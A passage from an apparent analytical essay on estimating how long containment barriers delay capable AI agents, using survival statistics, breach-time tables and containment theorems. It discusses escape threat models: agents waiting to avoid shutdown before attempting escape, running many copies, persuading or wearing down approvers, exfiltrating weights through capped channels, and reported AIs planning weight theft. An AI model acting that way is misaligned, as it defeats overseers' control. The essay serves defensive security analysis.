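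The difference comes from a small number of very hard tasks. The simplest case is a set of tasks in which x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − x)ᵏ dx = 1/(k + 1).

The average failure rate is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. A task with x at 50% would have only a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after nine attempts. The average falls slowly because the tasks that remain unsolved mostly have a tiny x. Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version of this. They showed that for a large number of attempts k, the average failure rate falls as k⁻ᵃ if the density of tasks near x = 0 is proportional to xᵃ⁻¹ and, under mild conditions, only if it is.

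One model in the refusal data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Attackers got it to comply with every request within the allowed attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average down.

The exponential fall on each task follows from the independence of the attempts, so it isn't separate evidence about how barriers behave. Other sets of tasks might not produce a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that the pattern appears partly because test designers deliberately include tasks of varied difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to interesting patterns. A laboratory's own barriers may have a very different spread of difficulty, and an average from a public test would then be a poor guide to them.

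These curves do count against one version of the all-or-nothing view. If x were always 0 or 1, the first attempt would solve every task the model could ever solve, and further attempts would add nothing. The average kept improving with more attempts, so x was between 0 and 1 for at least some tasks.

### A falling hazard without stronger barriers

If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the first attempt at a task has a 50% chance of success. After nine failures the next attempt has a 9% chance, and after 99 failures it has a 1% chance. The chance falls because the easier tasks have already been solved and dropped out of the group, not because any task has become harder.

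The same thing happens to a hazard rate measured over a mixed group of barriers. For example, the group might contain 50 weak isolated machines, each with a 10% chance of being breached each day, and 50 strong ones, each with a 0.1% chance.

| Day | Weak machines still unbreached | Strong machines still unbreached | Average chance of a breach in the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 5.1% |
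| 7 | 24 | 50 | 3.3% |
| 30 | 2 | 49 | 0.5% |
| 60 | 0 | 47 | 0.1% |

The average daily risk falls about fortyfold in two months, even though each machine's daily risk stays constant. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the agents had run out of new attacks to try, or that the owners had fixed something.

The owners can apply the low figure to a machine that has lasted 60 days, because it is almost certainly a strong one. A newly built machine of unknown type still has a 5% chance of falling on its first day.

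Differences between tasks could also explain some of the decline Ord describes in the rate at which AI agents make fatal mistakes during a task. If an agent's rate of fatal mistakes is constant within each task but higher on some tasks than on others, the agent will appear to become more reliable the longer it has gone without a fatal mistake. The data he discusses don't establish how much of the decline comes from these differences.

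### Both views in one formula

Medical statisticians have long studied groups in which some people will never experience the event of interest. In 1949, Boag examined the survival of 121 women with breast cancer. He proposed that treatment permanently cures a proportion of patients, while the rest remain at risk of dying of the disease after varying lengths of time (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024, *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*). Berkson and Gage developed the idea in 1952, and statisticians now call it the mixture cure model.

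In this model, a barrier that never falls corresponds to a cured patient. The model needs one addition to represent the all-or-nothing view, which is a chance of immediate failure. Louzada, de Oliveira and Moreira (2015), in *The zero-inflated cure rate regression model*, made this addition for bank loans. Some borrowers are fraudsters who never make a payment, some pay for a while and then default, and others never default. Applied to barriers, the survival function is

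S(t) = q + (1 − p − q)G(t),

where p is the chance that the barrier falls at once, q is the chance that it never falls, and G(t) is the survival function of the barriers that fall eventually but not at once.

The two imaginary machines from the start are extreme cases of this formula. The steady machine has p = q = 0, and its G(t) shrinks by 10% a day. The split machine has p = 52% and q = 48%, if a breach within the first hour counts as "at once", so G(t) has no weight. A third machine might have p = 30%, q = 50%, and a 20% chance of behaving like the steady machine. Its survival function starts at 70%, drops to 60% after a week and 51% after a month, then settles at 50%.

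Supporters of a strict all-or-nothing view claim that p + q = 1 for any sufficiently capable agent. Supporters of the proportional view claim that p and q are both close to zero and that doubling a barrier's strength doubles the time scale of G(t). Most of the disagreement is then about the size of 1 − p − q, and positions between these two are possible.

They also differ on what strengthening a barrier does. On the third machine, doubling the delay in G raises the chance of surviving a week from 60% to 64%. Moving ten percentage points from p to q instead would raise it to 70%. Which improvement is worth more depends on what the defenders could do with the extra week.

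Both p and q depend on the agent, when the clock starts and the response deadline, as well as on the barrier. If the defenders need a day to react instead of an hour, every breach within the first day counts towards p. A supporter of the all-or-nothing view can therefore make p larger by choosing a longer deadline, and should name the deadline before looking at the data.

For a single barrier, p and q also express uncertainty about what kind of barrier it is. Similarly, Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) say in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that the cure model is best understood as describing proportions in a population, not as a tool for deciding which individual patients are cured.

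### Telling "never" from "not yet"

To estimate q, researchers have to watch for long enough. Maller and colleagues estimated from Boag's data that about 30% of the women were cured, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 48%. The survival curve was nearly flat after 90 months, except that one woman died at 120.6 months. If the study had stopped at 120 months, an analyst might have concluded that every woman alive after 90 months had been cured.

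Maller and colleagues therefore treat a flat stretch at the end of a curve as suggestive evidence of a cure, not proof. To estimate the cured proportion reliably, researchers need to follow patients for at least as long as the slowest uncured patient could take to have the event. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain that in a shorter study, nobody can distinguish a cured patient from one who will relapse later. They illustrate this with a leukaemia trial that lasted about 7.3 years. The curve for the full trial ends in a long flat stretch, but with only the first year of data, the curve is still falling when it ends.

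Doctors have some outside knowledge about how late a relapse can occur. They usually consider patients cured if they survive this type of leukaemia for five years. Nobody has comparable experience of how long a new AI agent might take to get past a barrier, and experience with an earlier agent may not apply.

Statistical checks can't fully replace this knowledge. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a check that starts by testing whether a model with a cured group fits the data better than one without. The analyst then estimates the fraction of the uncured group that has not had the event by the end of the study, and divides it by the same fraction for everyone in the study. This ratio must be below 5%, and the estimated cured proportion must be above 2.5%.

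Suppose half of a group of machines never fall, and the other half each have a 10% chance of falling each day. After 35 days, 2.5% of the vulnerable half and 51% of all the machines are still standing. The ratio of the first figure to the second is 4.9%, so a 35-day trial is just long enough to bring it below 5%.

However, a 35-day trial of the 50 weak and 50 strong machines in the table would look almost the same. Fewer than two of the strong machines would probably fall in that time, so the check might well classify the strong group as permanently safe, even though all but one or two of them would fall within ten years.

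Repeated short trials run into the same difficulty. If an agent fails to breach a barrier in 20 independent runs, the chance of success per run could still be substantial. The 95% upper bound is the value of x for which 20 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − x)²⁰ = 0.05, so x = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

A barrier with a 14% chance of falling per run lasts about seven runs on average, so 20 unbroken runs are compatible with a barrier that would probably fall within the next 20. Testers need 299 runs without a breach to bring the upper bound on that chance down to 1% and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%, and no number of runs brings it to zero.

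The bound also applies only to runs of the same length under the same conditions. If breaking a barrier takes at least 200 million tokens, an agent limited to 100 million per run will fail in all of a thousand runs, even though a longer run could succeed.

Schaeffer and colleagues faced a version of this problem because they couldn't measure success rates that were above zero but below one divided by the number of attempts. They knew how many tasks had rates too low to measure, but not what those rates were. So they fitted a curve to all the tasks together, made it match the number of unmeasured tasks, and used its shape to estimate how the unmeasured rates were distributed. On simulated data, their predictions of how the average would change had about a tenth of the relative error of the usual method. The same approach could let tests of barriers use far fewer attempts. But a smooth curve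 gives no probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so it assumes that q is zero instead of testing whether it is.

### How steeply success rises with capability

The hundred thresholds were perfectly sharp. A real barrier might be one that a weak agent rarely breaches, a better agent breaches half the time, and a still better agent breaches almost always. A simple formula for the probability that an agent of capability C breaches a barrier of difficulty D is

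P(breach) = 1/(1 + (D/C)ᵇ),

where b is the steepness. The probability is 50% when C equals D. It is 10% when (D/C)ᵇ is 9, and 90% when (D/C)ᵇ is 1/9, so going from 10% to 90% requires multiplying capability by 81^(1/b).

The last column of the next table converts this into time, as an illustration rather than a forecast. The conversion uses AISI's time horizon as the measure of capability and assumes that the horizon keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February 2026.

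| Steepness b | Rise in capability from 10% to 90% | Time at one doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81-fold | 30 months |
| 2 | 9-fold | 15 months |
| 4 | 3-fold | 7 months |
| 10 | 1.55-fold | 3 months |

With b at 1, a laboratory has more than two years between its first occasional breaches and routine ones. With b at 10, it has about three months, so a laboratory that tests agents only twice a year might see no breaches in one test and breaches in almost every attempt in the next. Success at a given level of capability still varies between attempts, but the laboratory would see something very close to a threshold.

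The assumed rate of progress matters less than the steepness. With any single model left out, AISI's estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which gives 26 to 32 months for b = 1. AISI's November 2025 estimate of a doubling every eight months gives 51 months. The newest models in AISI's May 2026 report were well ahead of both trends, so all of these times may be too long.

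Nobody has measured b for a capable agent against a single strong barrier. AISI says that its tasks are too short to determine how sharply the newest models' reliability would fall on longer ones. Even a curve fitted to a set of tasks doesn't give the steepness of any one barrier. The same formula describes the share of barriers broken when every barrier has a perfectly sharp threshold and the thresholds vary around a median of D. A low b can therefore mean that each barrier gives way gradually, or that sharp thresholds are widely scattered.

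METR fits a curve of this form to agents' success on software tasks of different lengths. Its slope combines the steepness on each task with the differences between tasks that take people equally long. An owner who expected two years' warning because the slope was gentle could therefore see her own barrier fall without any.

### An experiment that separates the views

Toxicologists have a similar dispute about why a given dose of poison kills some fish and not others. One theory is that each fish has its own tolerance and dies as soon as the dose exceeds it. The other is that all the fish have the same tolerance, and above it each one has a certain chance of dying. *A Method to Predict and Understand Fish Survival Under Dynamic Chemical Stress* (Ashauer, Thorbek and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical experiment. A pulse of poison kills 50 fish out of 100, and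 the survivors receive an identical pulse once they have completely recovered. If fish differ in tolerance, the second pulse kills none, because the survivors can all withstand it. If death is a matter of chance, it kills 25 of the remaining 50.

The equivalent for barriers is to give the same agent a second attempt. Suppose it breaks 50 out of 100 barriers the first time. A second attempt on the other 50 should break none if the barriers have sharp thresholds, and about 25 if each barrier has a 50% chance of falling on every attempt. A result in between would suggest that the barriers differ and that chance also affects the outcome.

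The fish research also shows why the results of such a test can be hard to interpret. Ashauer, Albert and colleagues (2016) report in *Modelling survival* that both accounts often fit the same data about equally well. Mistakes in the set-up can also make one look like the other. If the poison breaks down during a trial without anyone noticing, deaths tail off, and chance deaths look as if they were caused by differences in tolerance. An agent that loses access to a tool partway through a trial could mislead testers in the same way.

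They also simulated data from a model that includes both mechanisms and tried to recover its settings. The estimates were reasonably accurate with 100 animals at each dose, but some were much worse with 20.

A second attempt on a group of barriers still gives only an average across the group. To measure how steeply the chance of breaching one barrier rises with capability, testers would need to make many independent attempts on that barrier with agents at several levels of capability. They should restore the barrier to the same state before each attempt, give the agent no memory of earlier attempts, and measure each agent's capability beforehand on other tasks.

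To tell a gradual rise in success from a sharp threshold, testers need agents with similar levels of capability. Suppose one agent's capability is half the barrier's difficulty and another's is twice the difficulty. With b at 1, they succeed 33% and 67% of the time. With b at 10, they succeed 0.1% and 99.9% of the time, which testers couldn't distinguish from a sharp threshold without thousands of attempts. Agents 10% below and 10% above the difficulty would make the difference much clearer, because with b at 10 they would succeed 26% and 72% of the time, while a sharp threshold would still give 0% and 100%. Developers could get agents this similar by saving copies of a model at intervals during training.

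AISI's published results are too coarse to distinguish a sharp threshold from a gentle slope. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy fits a threshold, but it also fits a slope if Astra was far more capable than Sol, and AISI had no agent between the two. AISI's two versions of Mythos Preview were probably closer in capability, but ten attempts per version are too few to estimate a slope.

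Testers should record the time of every breach as well as the number of successes. An agent whose breaches take between two days and two weeks fits the proportional view much better than the all-or-nothing view, even if it succeeds in every attempt. With breach times from enough attempts, testers could estimate p and G at each level of capability, and at least put an upper bound on q. At Astra's median cost of $429 per run on Zero Energy, 100 attempts would cost about $43,000 for each agent, and probably more for agents that keep failing until they reach the limit.

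## What does greater capability remove from breach time, and what remains?

GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra to break into AISI's Zero Energy network. Whether a still better agent could do it in minutes depends on how the attacker spends its time. Some of the time is spent on search, looking for a way past the barrier. Some is spent on execution, carrying out an attack the attacker already understands, such as by running programs and copying data. The rest is spent waiting for events outside the attacker's control, such as the technician's Monday visit to the isolated machine.

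Suppose a human team would need 234 hours to breach a barrier, with 200 spent on search, 10 on execution and 24 on waiting.

| Agent's speed compared with the team | Total if only search is faster | Total if search and execution are faster |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 234 hours | 234 hours |
| 10 times | 54 hours | 45 hours |
| 100 times | 36 hours | 26 hours |
| 1,000 times | 34 hours | 24 hours |

If only search gets faster, the first tenfold improvement saves 180 hours, and the next hundredfold improvement saves less than 20. Breach time approaches the time taken by everything other than search, not zero as in the all-or-nothing view. Dividing 60 days by a thousand, as in the proportional view, is also wrong because that would require every part of breach time to shrink by the same factor.

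The split also changes what counts as strengthening the barrier. Doubling the search adds 200 hours for the human team but only 12 minutes for an agent a thousand times as fast. An extra day of waiting delays both by a day.

The 34 hours aren't a guaranteed minimum, though. If the wait and the search begin together, they overlap. An agent ten times as fast as the team then finishes searching after 20 hours, waits four more, and needs 34 hours in total instead of 54. A better agent may also find a route with less waiting. For example, a false report that the machine is overheating might bring the technician on Thursday.

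The amount of waiting in an attack depends largely on whether any step has to happen outside the computer. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) concedes that in purely digital domains, experiments run at computational speed. An agent probing a copy of its isolation software can test an idea and see the result almost immediately, while one that needs a delivery or a person's reply has to wait.

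### What copies add

A developer can run copies of a capable agent on all the available hardware, and the copies can divide the search. How much this helps depends on whether the copies fail for the same reasons.

Suppose one copy has a 10% chance of finding a barrier's flaw within an hour. This could be true in two different situations. In the first, each copy has an independent 10% chance. In the second, there's an 80% chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot shared by all copies, which means none will ever find it. Otherwise, each copy has an independent 50% chance of finding it within an hour.

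| Copies | Chance of success in an hour, independent copies | Chance of success in an hour, possible shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 20% |

If the copies are independent, an attacker can make a breach nearly certain by running enough of them. With the possible blind spot, a hundred copies do barely better than four, and S(t) levels off at 80% however long they run. In either case, a tester who runs one copy for an hour on each of many barriers would see about 10% of them fall. She has to run several copies on the same barrier to tell the two cases apart.

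Real copies presumably fall between the two. Mythos Preview's mixed results on The Last Ones suggest that identical copies of a model don't all get stuck in the same place. An attacker can also combine models from several developers, whose blind spots may differ.

Running more copies doesn't shorten the other kinds of delay. A hundred copies on the isolated machine must all wait until Monday, and if they share one outgoing connection, they can't send a large file any faster than one copy could.

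### An agent that waits for its moment

An agent may delay its attempt as well as rehearse against a copy of the barrier. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Can we just pull the plug?* that an AI smarter than people would have an incentive to hide its intentions and wait until nobody could stop it.

The agent has this incentive if it would lose something by failing. Suppose a failed attempt would get it shut down for good, and its chance of success is 50% today and 60% next week. If there is a 10% chance that the laboratory replaces it before then, waiting gives it a 54% chance of success (0.9 × 60%), so it should wait. If the chance of replacement is 25%, waiting gives it only 45%, so it should try now. How long a barrier stays unbroken may therefore depend on how often the laboratory replaces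 its agents, which is not a property of the barrier.

This makes a quiet period hard to interpret. Suppose an agent has spent 90 days on the isolated machine without getting out. If it made one independent attempt each day, the owner can be 95% confident that its chance of success per day was below about 3.3%. If it made no attempts, the 90 days provide no evidence about the barrier. If it then escapes on day 91, minutes after its first attempt, neither those minutes nor the three months since its installation measure the barrier's strength.

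Yudkowsky and Soares describe an incentive, but a given agent may not act on it. To do so, the agent would need aims that extend beyond its current task, a good estimate of its chances of success, and the ability to hide its preparations from anyone reading its logs. *Can we just pull the plug?* itself says that companies have repeatedly caught AIs planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and have explained each case away. Those AIs evidently didn't wait until success was likely. Later ones may be more careful, but outsiders would have trouble telling a more careful agent from one that had stopped trying.

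Testers can avoid part of the problem by telling the agent to attack, as AISI does. They then know when the attack starts and can see the agent's effort, but this works only if the agent really tries.

### Limits that don't depend on intelligence

Some barriers seem not to depend on how inventive the attacker is. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that provable defences generally rest on a security assumption, which must stay true for the proof to apply. In cryptography, the assumption might be that a certain mathematical problem is hard; in computer security, it might be that the attacker can't tamper with a small trusted core of hardware and software. For AI agents, it is unclear what the assumption could be. So for each limit that might hold against any agent, we should ask what must stay true for it to hold.

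#### Search without a shortcut

Any attacker who tries every key of a well-made cipher needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the key's length. Cryptographers assume that no shortcut exists, but nobody has proved this for the ciphers people use in practice. SIKE's designers relied on a similar assumption until Castryck and Decru found an attack.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern collects objections to a broader version of the argument. According to that version, many important problems become steeply harder as they grow, so even a far more intelligent AI could solve only slightly larger ones than people can. Gwern replies that results about how hard problems are usually apply to exact solutions in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard hard problem, yet people have solved a case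 with 85,900 cities exactly. For about 1.9 million cities, they have found a route within 0.05% of the shortest.

These two objections apply less to ciphers than to route planning. A cipher's designer picks keys at random so that the typical case is as hard as the worst, and an approximate answer is usually worthless because a key with a few wrong digits decrypts nothing. Gwern also points out that an agent can use better hardware or more of it. That speeds up any search, but a designer who expects the attacker to become a hundred million times as fast can compensate by making the key 27 bits longer.

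Gwern's objection that an agent can change the problem is more damaging. The documents Edward Snowden leaked showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) mostly got past encryption without solving hard mathematical problems. It intercepted computers in the post to plant hardware in them, obtained keys through legal orders and break-ins, and used software flaws long before the public knew of them. Gwern judges that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security. Even if a search would take longer than the age of the universe, an attacker could get the secret in an afternoon by another method.

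Small advantages can also add up over a long attack. In Gwern's example, a chess program with an expected score of 94% against the strongest human player has about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. The same arithmetic applies to a 32-step attack, like the one on The Last Ones, if a single mistake ruins it. If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 99%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 19% to 72%. A small improvement on each step can therefore make a barrier seem to fail suddenly.

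Gwern concedes that limited computing power might matter for an AI permanently confined to one computer, but then asks how intelligent such an AI could be if it can't get out. As a reply to someone defending containment, this is circular, because the two sides disagree about whether a very intelligent agent can get out.

#### One-time pads

Faster search is useless against a one-time pad. The sender combines each letter of a message with one letter of a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. An attacker who intercepts four encrypted letters and tries every possible key gets STOP from one key, OPEN from another, and every other four-letter combination from the rest. Nothing in the intercepted text favours one over another, so even unlimited computing power doesn't help. Shannon proved this in his 1949 paper.

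The proof assumes that the key is truly random, that nobody reuses it, and that the attacker never sees it. Reusing the key breaks secrecy because an attacker can subtract one encrypted message from the other, which cancels the key and leaves a combination of the two messages.

The agent might try to predict the key by modelling the physical device that generates it, but physics makes this difficult. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* uses chaos theory to show that some tasks have a low performance ceiling for any intelligence, because uncertainty in a chaotic system grows exponentially with time. If uncertainty about the device's state doubled every microsecond, measuring that state a million times more precisely would extend the agent's predictions by only about 20 microseconds.

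But the pad protects a message from an outsider, which is different from keeping an agent on a machine. It could stop the agent from reading a password that two employees exchange, but not from sending out data it already holds. It doesn't prevent tampering either. An attacker who knows that a certain digit in an encrypted payment order is a 1 can change it to a 9 without knowing the key.

#### A missing channel

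An agent can't get data out of a machine that has no path out, however intelligent the agent is. Relying on this assumes that the owner has listed every path, including unintended ones. According to Gwern, the NSA's malware crossed to isolated networks on USB drives and hid in hard disk firmware, where wiping the disk doesn't remove it.

The overlooked path is often more ordinary than that. In 2026, misconfigurations let AI agents get out of test environments that their operators had believed were isolated.

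The absence of a channel is the clearest all-or-nothing barrier in practice. If the owner's list of channels is complete, the agent never gets out that way. If the list has a gap, the delay depends on how quickly the agent notices it, and strengthening the known barriers does not increase the delay.

### A limit on the data rate

By contrast, a cap on how fast data can leave a machine imposes the same delay however capable the attacker is. Sending one terabyte at one megabyte a second takes 11.6 days, and halving the rate doubles the time. On the proportional view, barriers in general work this way.

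It does need assumptions about what the attacker has to send. If the agent can compress the terabyte tenfold, the time falls to about 28 hours. Information theory limits how far lossless compression can go, but an agent may need less data. *Can we just pull the plug?* suggests that an escaping AI might work out how to run much smaller and more efficient copies of itself on stolen computers. The sizes in this table are illustrative.

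| What the agent sends | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a second | Time at 1 kilobyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 128-bit key | 16 bytes | 16 microseconds | 16 milliseconds |
| A 1,000-word message | 6 kilobytes | 6 milliseconds | 6 seconds |
| A small model | 20 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 7.6 months |
| A large model, compressed tenfold | 100 gigabytes | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| A large model | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 32 years |

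A cap on outbound data that delays the theft of a large model for weeks doesn't noticeably delay sending out a stolen password or a message asking someone outside for help. Breach time is therefore long and predictable for the first kind of breach and almost zero for the others, so an owner who quotes a single figure has to say which breach it refers to.

The cap must also cover every route by which data can leave. A technician who carries out a full one-terabyte drive once a week moves more data in that time than the one-megabyte line could.

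A tight enough cap makes even short messages slow. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's idea of letting the AI answer only yes-or-no questions. If its operators ask 100 of these a day, and the agent can't signal in any other way, such as through the time it takes to answer, it can send at most 100 bits a day. Sending a 128-bit key then takes two days, and sending a 1,000-word message takes about 16 months. But the laboratory gets its useful answers through the same channel, so it also gives up almost everything it built the agent to produce. Alfonseca and colleagues consider this trade-off between security and usefulness a crucial concern with containment.

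### RAND's hypothesis and its critics

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, of the research organisation RAND, hypothesise that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible because it would still face limits of this kind, set by computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. They want to build safeguards from these limits using the method of security engineers, who start from basic building blocks whose strength comes from mathematics or physics, combine them by fixed rules, and state exactly what the attacker can do.

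In Vermeer and Heitzenrater's example, Alice and Bob exchange messages that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. Each time AIvan's assumed abilities increase, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add a safeguard. They move their keys offline and add shielding that blocks radio signals, then switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater say each layer requires more effort from the attacker and gives the defenders more time.

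Time describes the benefit of some layers better than others. A capped data rate delays AIvan, whereas a one-time pad, if Alice and Bob use it properly, prevents him from ever reading the message by intercepting it. If he gets the key, he can read it immediately. The hypothesis describes the benefit as time, even though confidence in it rests partly on barriers that hold forever.

Critics reply that people have already beaten most of these safeguards. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, reached computers with no internet connection. Radio shielding doesn't stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building. Encryption fails when a key holder gives up the key, and a narrow connection can still carry a short message. If human attackers could do all that, a superintelligence presumably could too. Timing is also a problem, because Alice and Bob add each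 safeguard in response to a new threat. Redesigning and testing real systems can take years, and an AI's abilities might grow faster than that.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* probably contains the best answer to the first objection, although it doesn't reply to it directly. It examines the premise that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that leads to critical functions and that a superintelligence will find it. For a fast bypass, the agent must locate such a flaw, have the information and means of action to exploit it, and act before anyone takes countermeasures. Whether it can do this depends on how the particular system is built, so the premise doesn't follow from superintelligence alone.

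Stuxnet is consistent with this answer, since it shows that one isolated installation had a way in, and an installation that never connects an outside drive doesn't have that one. But if security depends on the particular system, the burden of proof shifts to the defender, who has to show that her own system denies the agent at least one of the three. A few months without a breach aren't enough to show that. Countermeasures are the least reliable of the three when the whole attack runs at computational speed.

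The answer doesn't address the objection about timing. RAND seems to regard both matters as open. Its *Planning and Preparedness* says that RAND researchers are asking what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system, and that the tools for a crisis must exist long before it arrives.

### People who approve requests

Many barriers depend on a person at some point, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as possible ways round an otherwise secure system. They hypothesise that persuasion is never certain to work and that attempting it exposes the AI to detection. They recommend requiring several people to authorise an action, or splitting a secret among them. In one common scheme, any three of five employees can combine their parts to recover a key, but two parts reveal nothing about it.

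AI systems are already very persuasive. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes four studies comparing AI and human persuaders. In part of this research, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. The strongest persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, which is much less capable than the best model available by late 2026.

Giving to a well-known charity is much easier than breaking a security rule, so a laboratory can't use these results to estimate how often its approvers would give in. But the results are a reason not to assume that an AI would be no better than a human con artist at persuading them. A threefold advantage also matters more when several people have to agree. Suppose an agent makes one request a day, and each approver has either a 10% or a 30% chance of agreeing, independently of the others.

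| Approvers who must all agree | Average wait at 10% each | Average wait at 30% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 3 days |
| 2 | 100 days | 11 days |
| 3 | 1,000 days | 5 weeks |
| 5 | 270 years | 14 months |

Tripling the agent's chance of persuading each approver divides breach time by 3 with one approver, by 27 with three and by 243 with five. Adding approvers still lengthens breach time at every level of persuasiveness, provided they judge independently.

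Approvers can lose their independence without anyone arguing with them. In the comments on the forum post *powerful misaligned ais may be extremely persuasive*, one participant distinguishes persuasion from the temptation to defer to an AI on every strategic question because it is competent. An agent that has been right a thousand times may get its next request through all five approvers because each has stopped checking. Another example in the discussion is an AI that gets people to fire or distrust particular advisers. An agent could remove the one approver who keeps refusing in the same way.

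Detection may matter more than the number of approvers. If one refused request gets the agent shut down, three approvers who each agree 30% of the time leave it a 2.7% chance of ever succeeding by this route. But a refusal will lead to a shutdown only if the request looks like an attack. The technician at the isolated machine probably turns down files every week for ordinary reasons, and an agent whose requests look like everyone else's can keep making them.

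### Theorems about containment

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment is impossible in principle, because no program can solve the containment problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict that its program would harm people, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a procedure that correctly decides, for any program and any input, whether running that program on that input would cause harm. To show that no such procedure exists, they build a larger program around an arbitrary one. The larger program runs the original and, if the original finishes, carries out an action that harms people. It is harmful exactly when the original finishes, so a perfect harm checker could be used to determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that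 no general procedure can do that.

The proof is sound but narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that no single procedure can be right about every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this and note that people deal with other unsolvable problems, such as checking source code, by accepting approximate answers. They add that formal methods can verify restricted classes of programs, though they don't expect this to help with a superintelligence that takes in the state of the whole world.

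Their definition also requires the controller to let every harmless program act. A barrier that lets nothing out doesn't have to predict anything. The proof relies on such a barrier, since it assumes that isolation from the world keeps the original program from doing harm while it runs.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes this trade-off for guardrails, which are programs that decide which of an agent's programs may run on a computer. A guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. No algorithm can be both when the danger depends on what a program computes and some programs have it while others don't. A finite list of forbidden programs cannot be sound, because infinitely many programs are dangerous. But a guardrail can be sound if its owner accepts that it will also block harmless programs. The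 title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes the same limitation as a failure to certify some safe programs.

None of these theorems establishes how long a particular barrier lasts. Turing's result concerns whether a program will ever finish, with no time limit. We can find out whether it will finish within a billion steps by running it for that many steps. Likewise, the theorems don't rule out establishing that an agent on a given machine will stay there for a week, although doing so for a real agent could be hopelessly impractical.

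Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that even in the best case, a checker will have an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. If an agent can do no better than chance at finding a program that the checker wrongly passes, breach time depends on the size of that rate. An agent that submits 1,000 programs a day would get through after a day on average if the rate is one in a thousand, and after about 2,700 years if it is one in a billion. An agent that understands the checker well enough to construct such a program deliberately might need only one attempt in either case.

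## What is partial containment worth under each view?

If an agent will eventually get past a barrier, the barrier is worth whatever the defenders can do in the meantime. Let u(t) be the value of holding the agent back for a time t. The value of the barrier is the expected value of the time it secures:

V = E[u(T)],

where T is the breach time. Supporters of both views can accept this formula. They disagree about how likely different values of T are, whereas u depends on the defenders.

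### Two ways for time to be valuable

Each hour of delay is worth the same amount, v, if an escaped agent would do the same damage every hour until a fixed date H, when the passwords it has stolen expire. Containment is then worth V = v∫₀ᴴ S(t)dt, which is v times the average time the agent stays inside before H. Without an end date, any chance of permanent containment would make this average infinite.

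In other cases, delay helps only if it lasts past the response deadline. If the defenders need time r to stop the agent, and stopping it is worth B, then V = B × S(r). Planners at nuclear sites use a similar measure. Sandia National Laboratories' program *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* calculates the probability that guards arrive before intruders finish their task.

The two imaginary machines from the start show how much the choice matters. With a seven-day deadline, they are worth the same, since each has a 48% chance of holding that long. With a one-day deadline, the steady machine is worth almost twice as much as the split one, and with a 30-day deadline, about a twelfth as much. If every hour of a 30-day period counts equally, the steady machine holds for about nine days on average and the split machine for about 14.

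A delay of hours matters mainly when someone can use it to stop the agent, because safety research can do little to lower the risk in that time. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, considers much longer delays in an essay on slowing AI development to give safety research more time. He thinks the first few years would be the most valuable. People face other dangers while they wait for the benefits of safe AI, so by his figures further delay has to lower the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year to be worthwhile. A barrier has different drawbacks, since a contained agent can keep working. But if a year of research lowers the risk by one percentage point, 24 hours lowers it by only about 0.003 percentage points.

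### When the clock starts

Schwartau's time-based security, proposed in 1999, compares the time a defence holds with the time needed to detect an attack and react to it. In his example, robbers smash a jeweller's window, which sets off an alarm within a second, and they expect the police two minutes later. If nothing else protects the jewellery, they have 121 seconds to take it. A grille that takes three minutes to cut would save everything, while a one-minute grille would leave them about half that time. The one-minute grille still has some value because the robbers take jewellery piece by piece, but it would have none if they wanted a single diamond.

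A delay before anyone notices the attack doesn't help the defenders respond. A handbook on protecting nuclear sites from the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, makes this point and adds that all barriers can eventually be defeated. It counts an alarm as timely only if the attacker still needs more time to finish than the guards need to arrive. If the timely alarms have independent detection probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, the chance of interrupting the attacker is

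1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…

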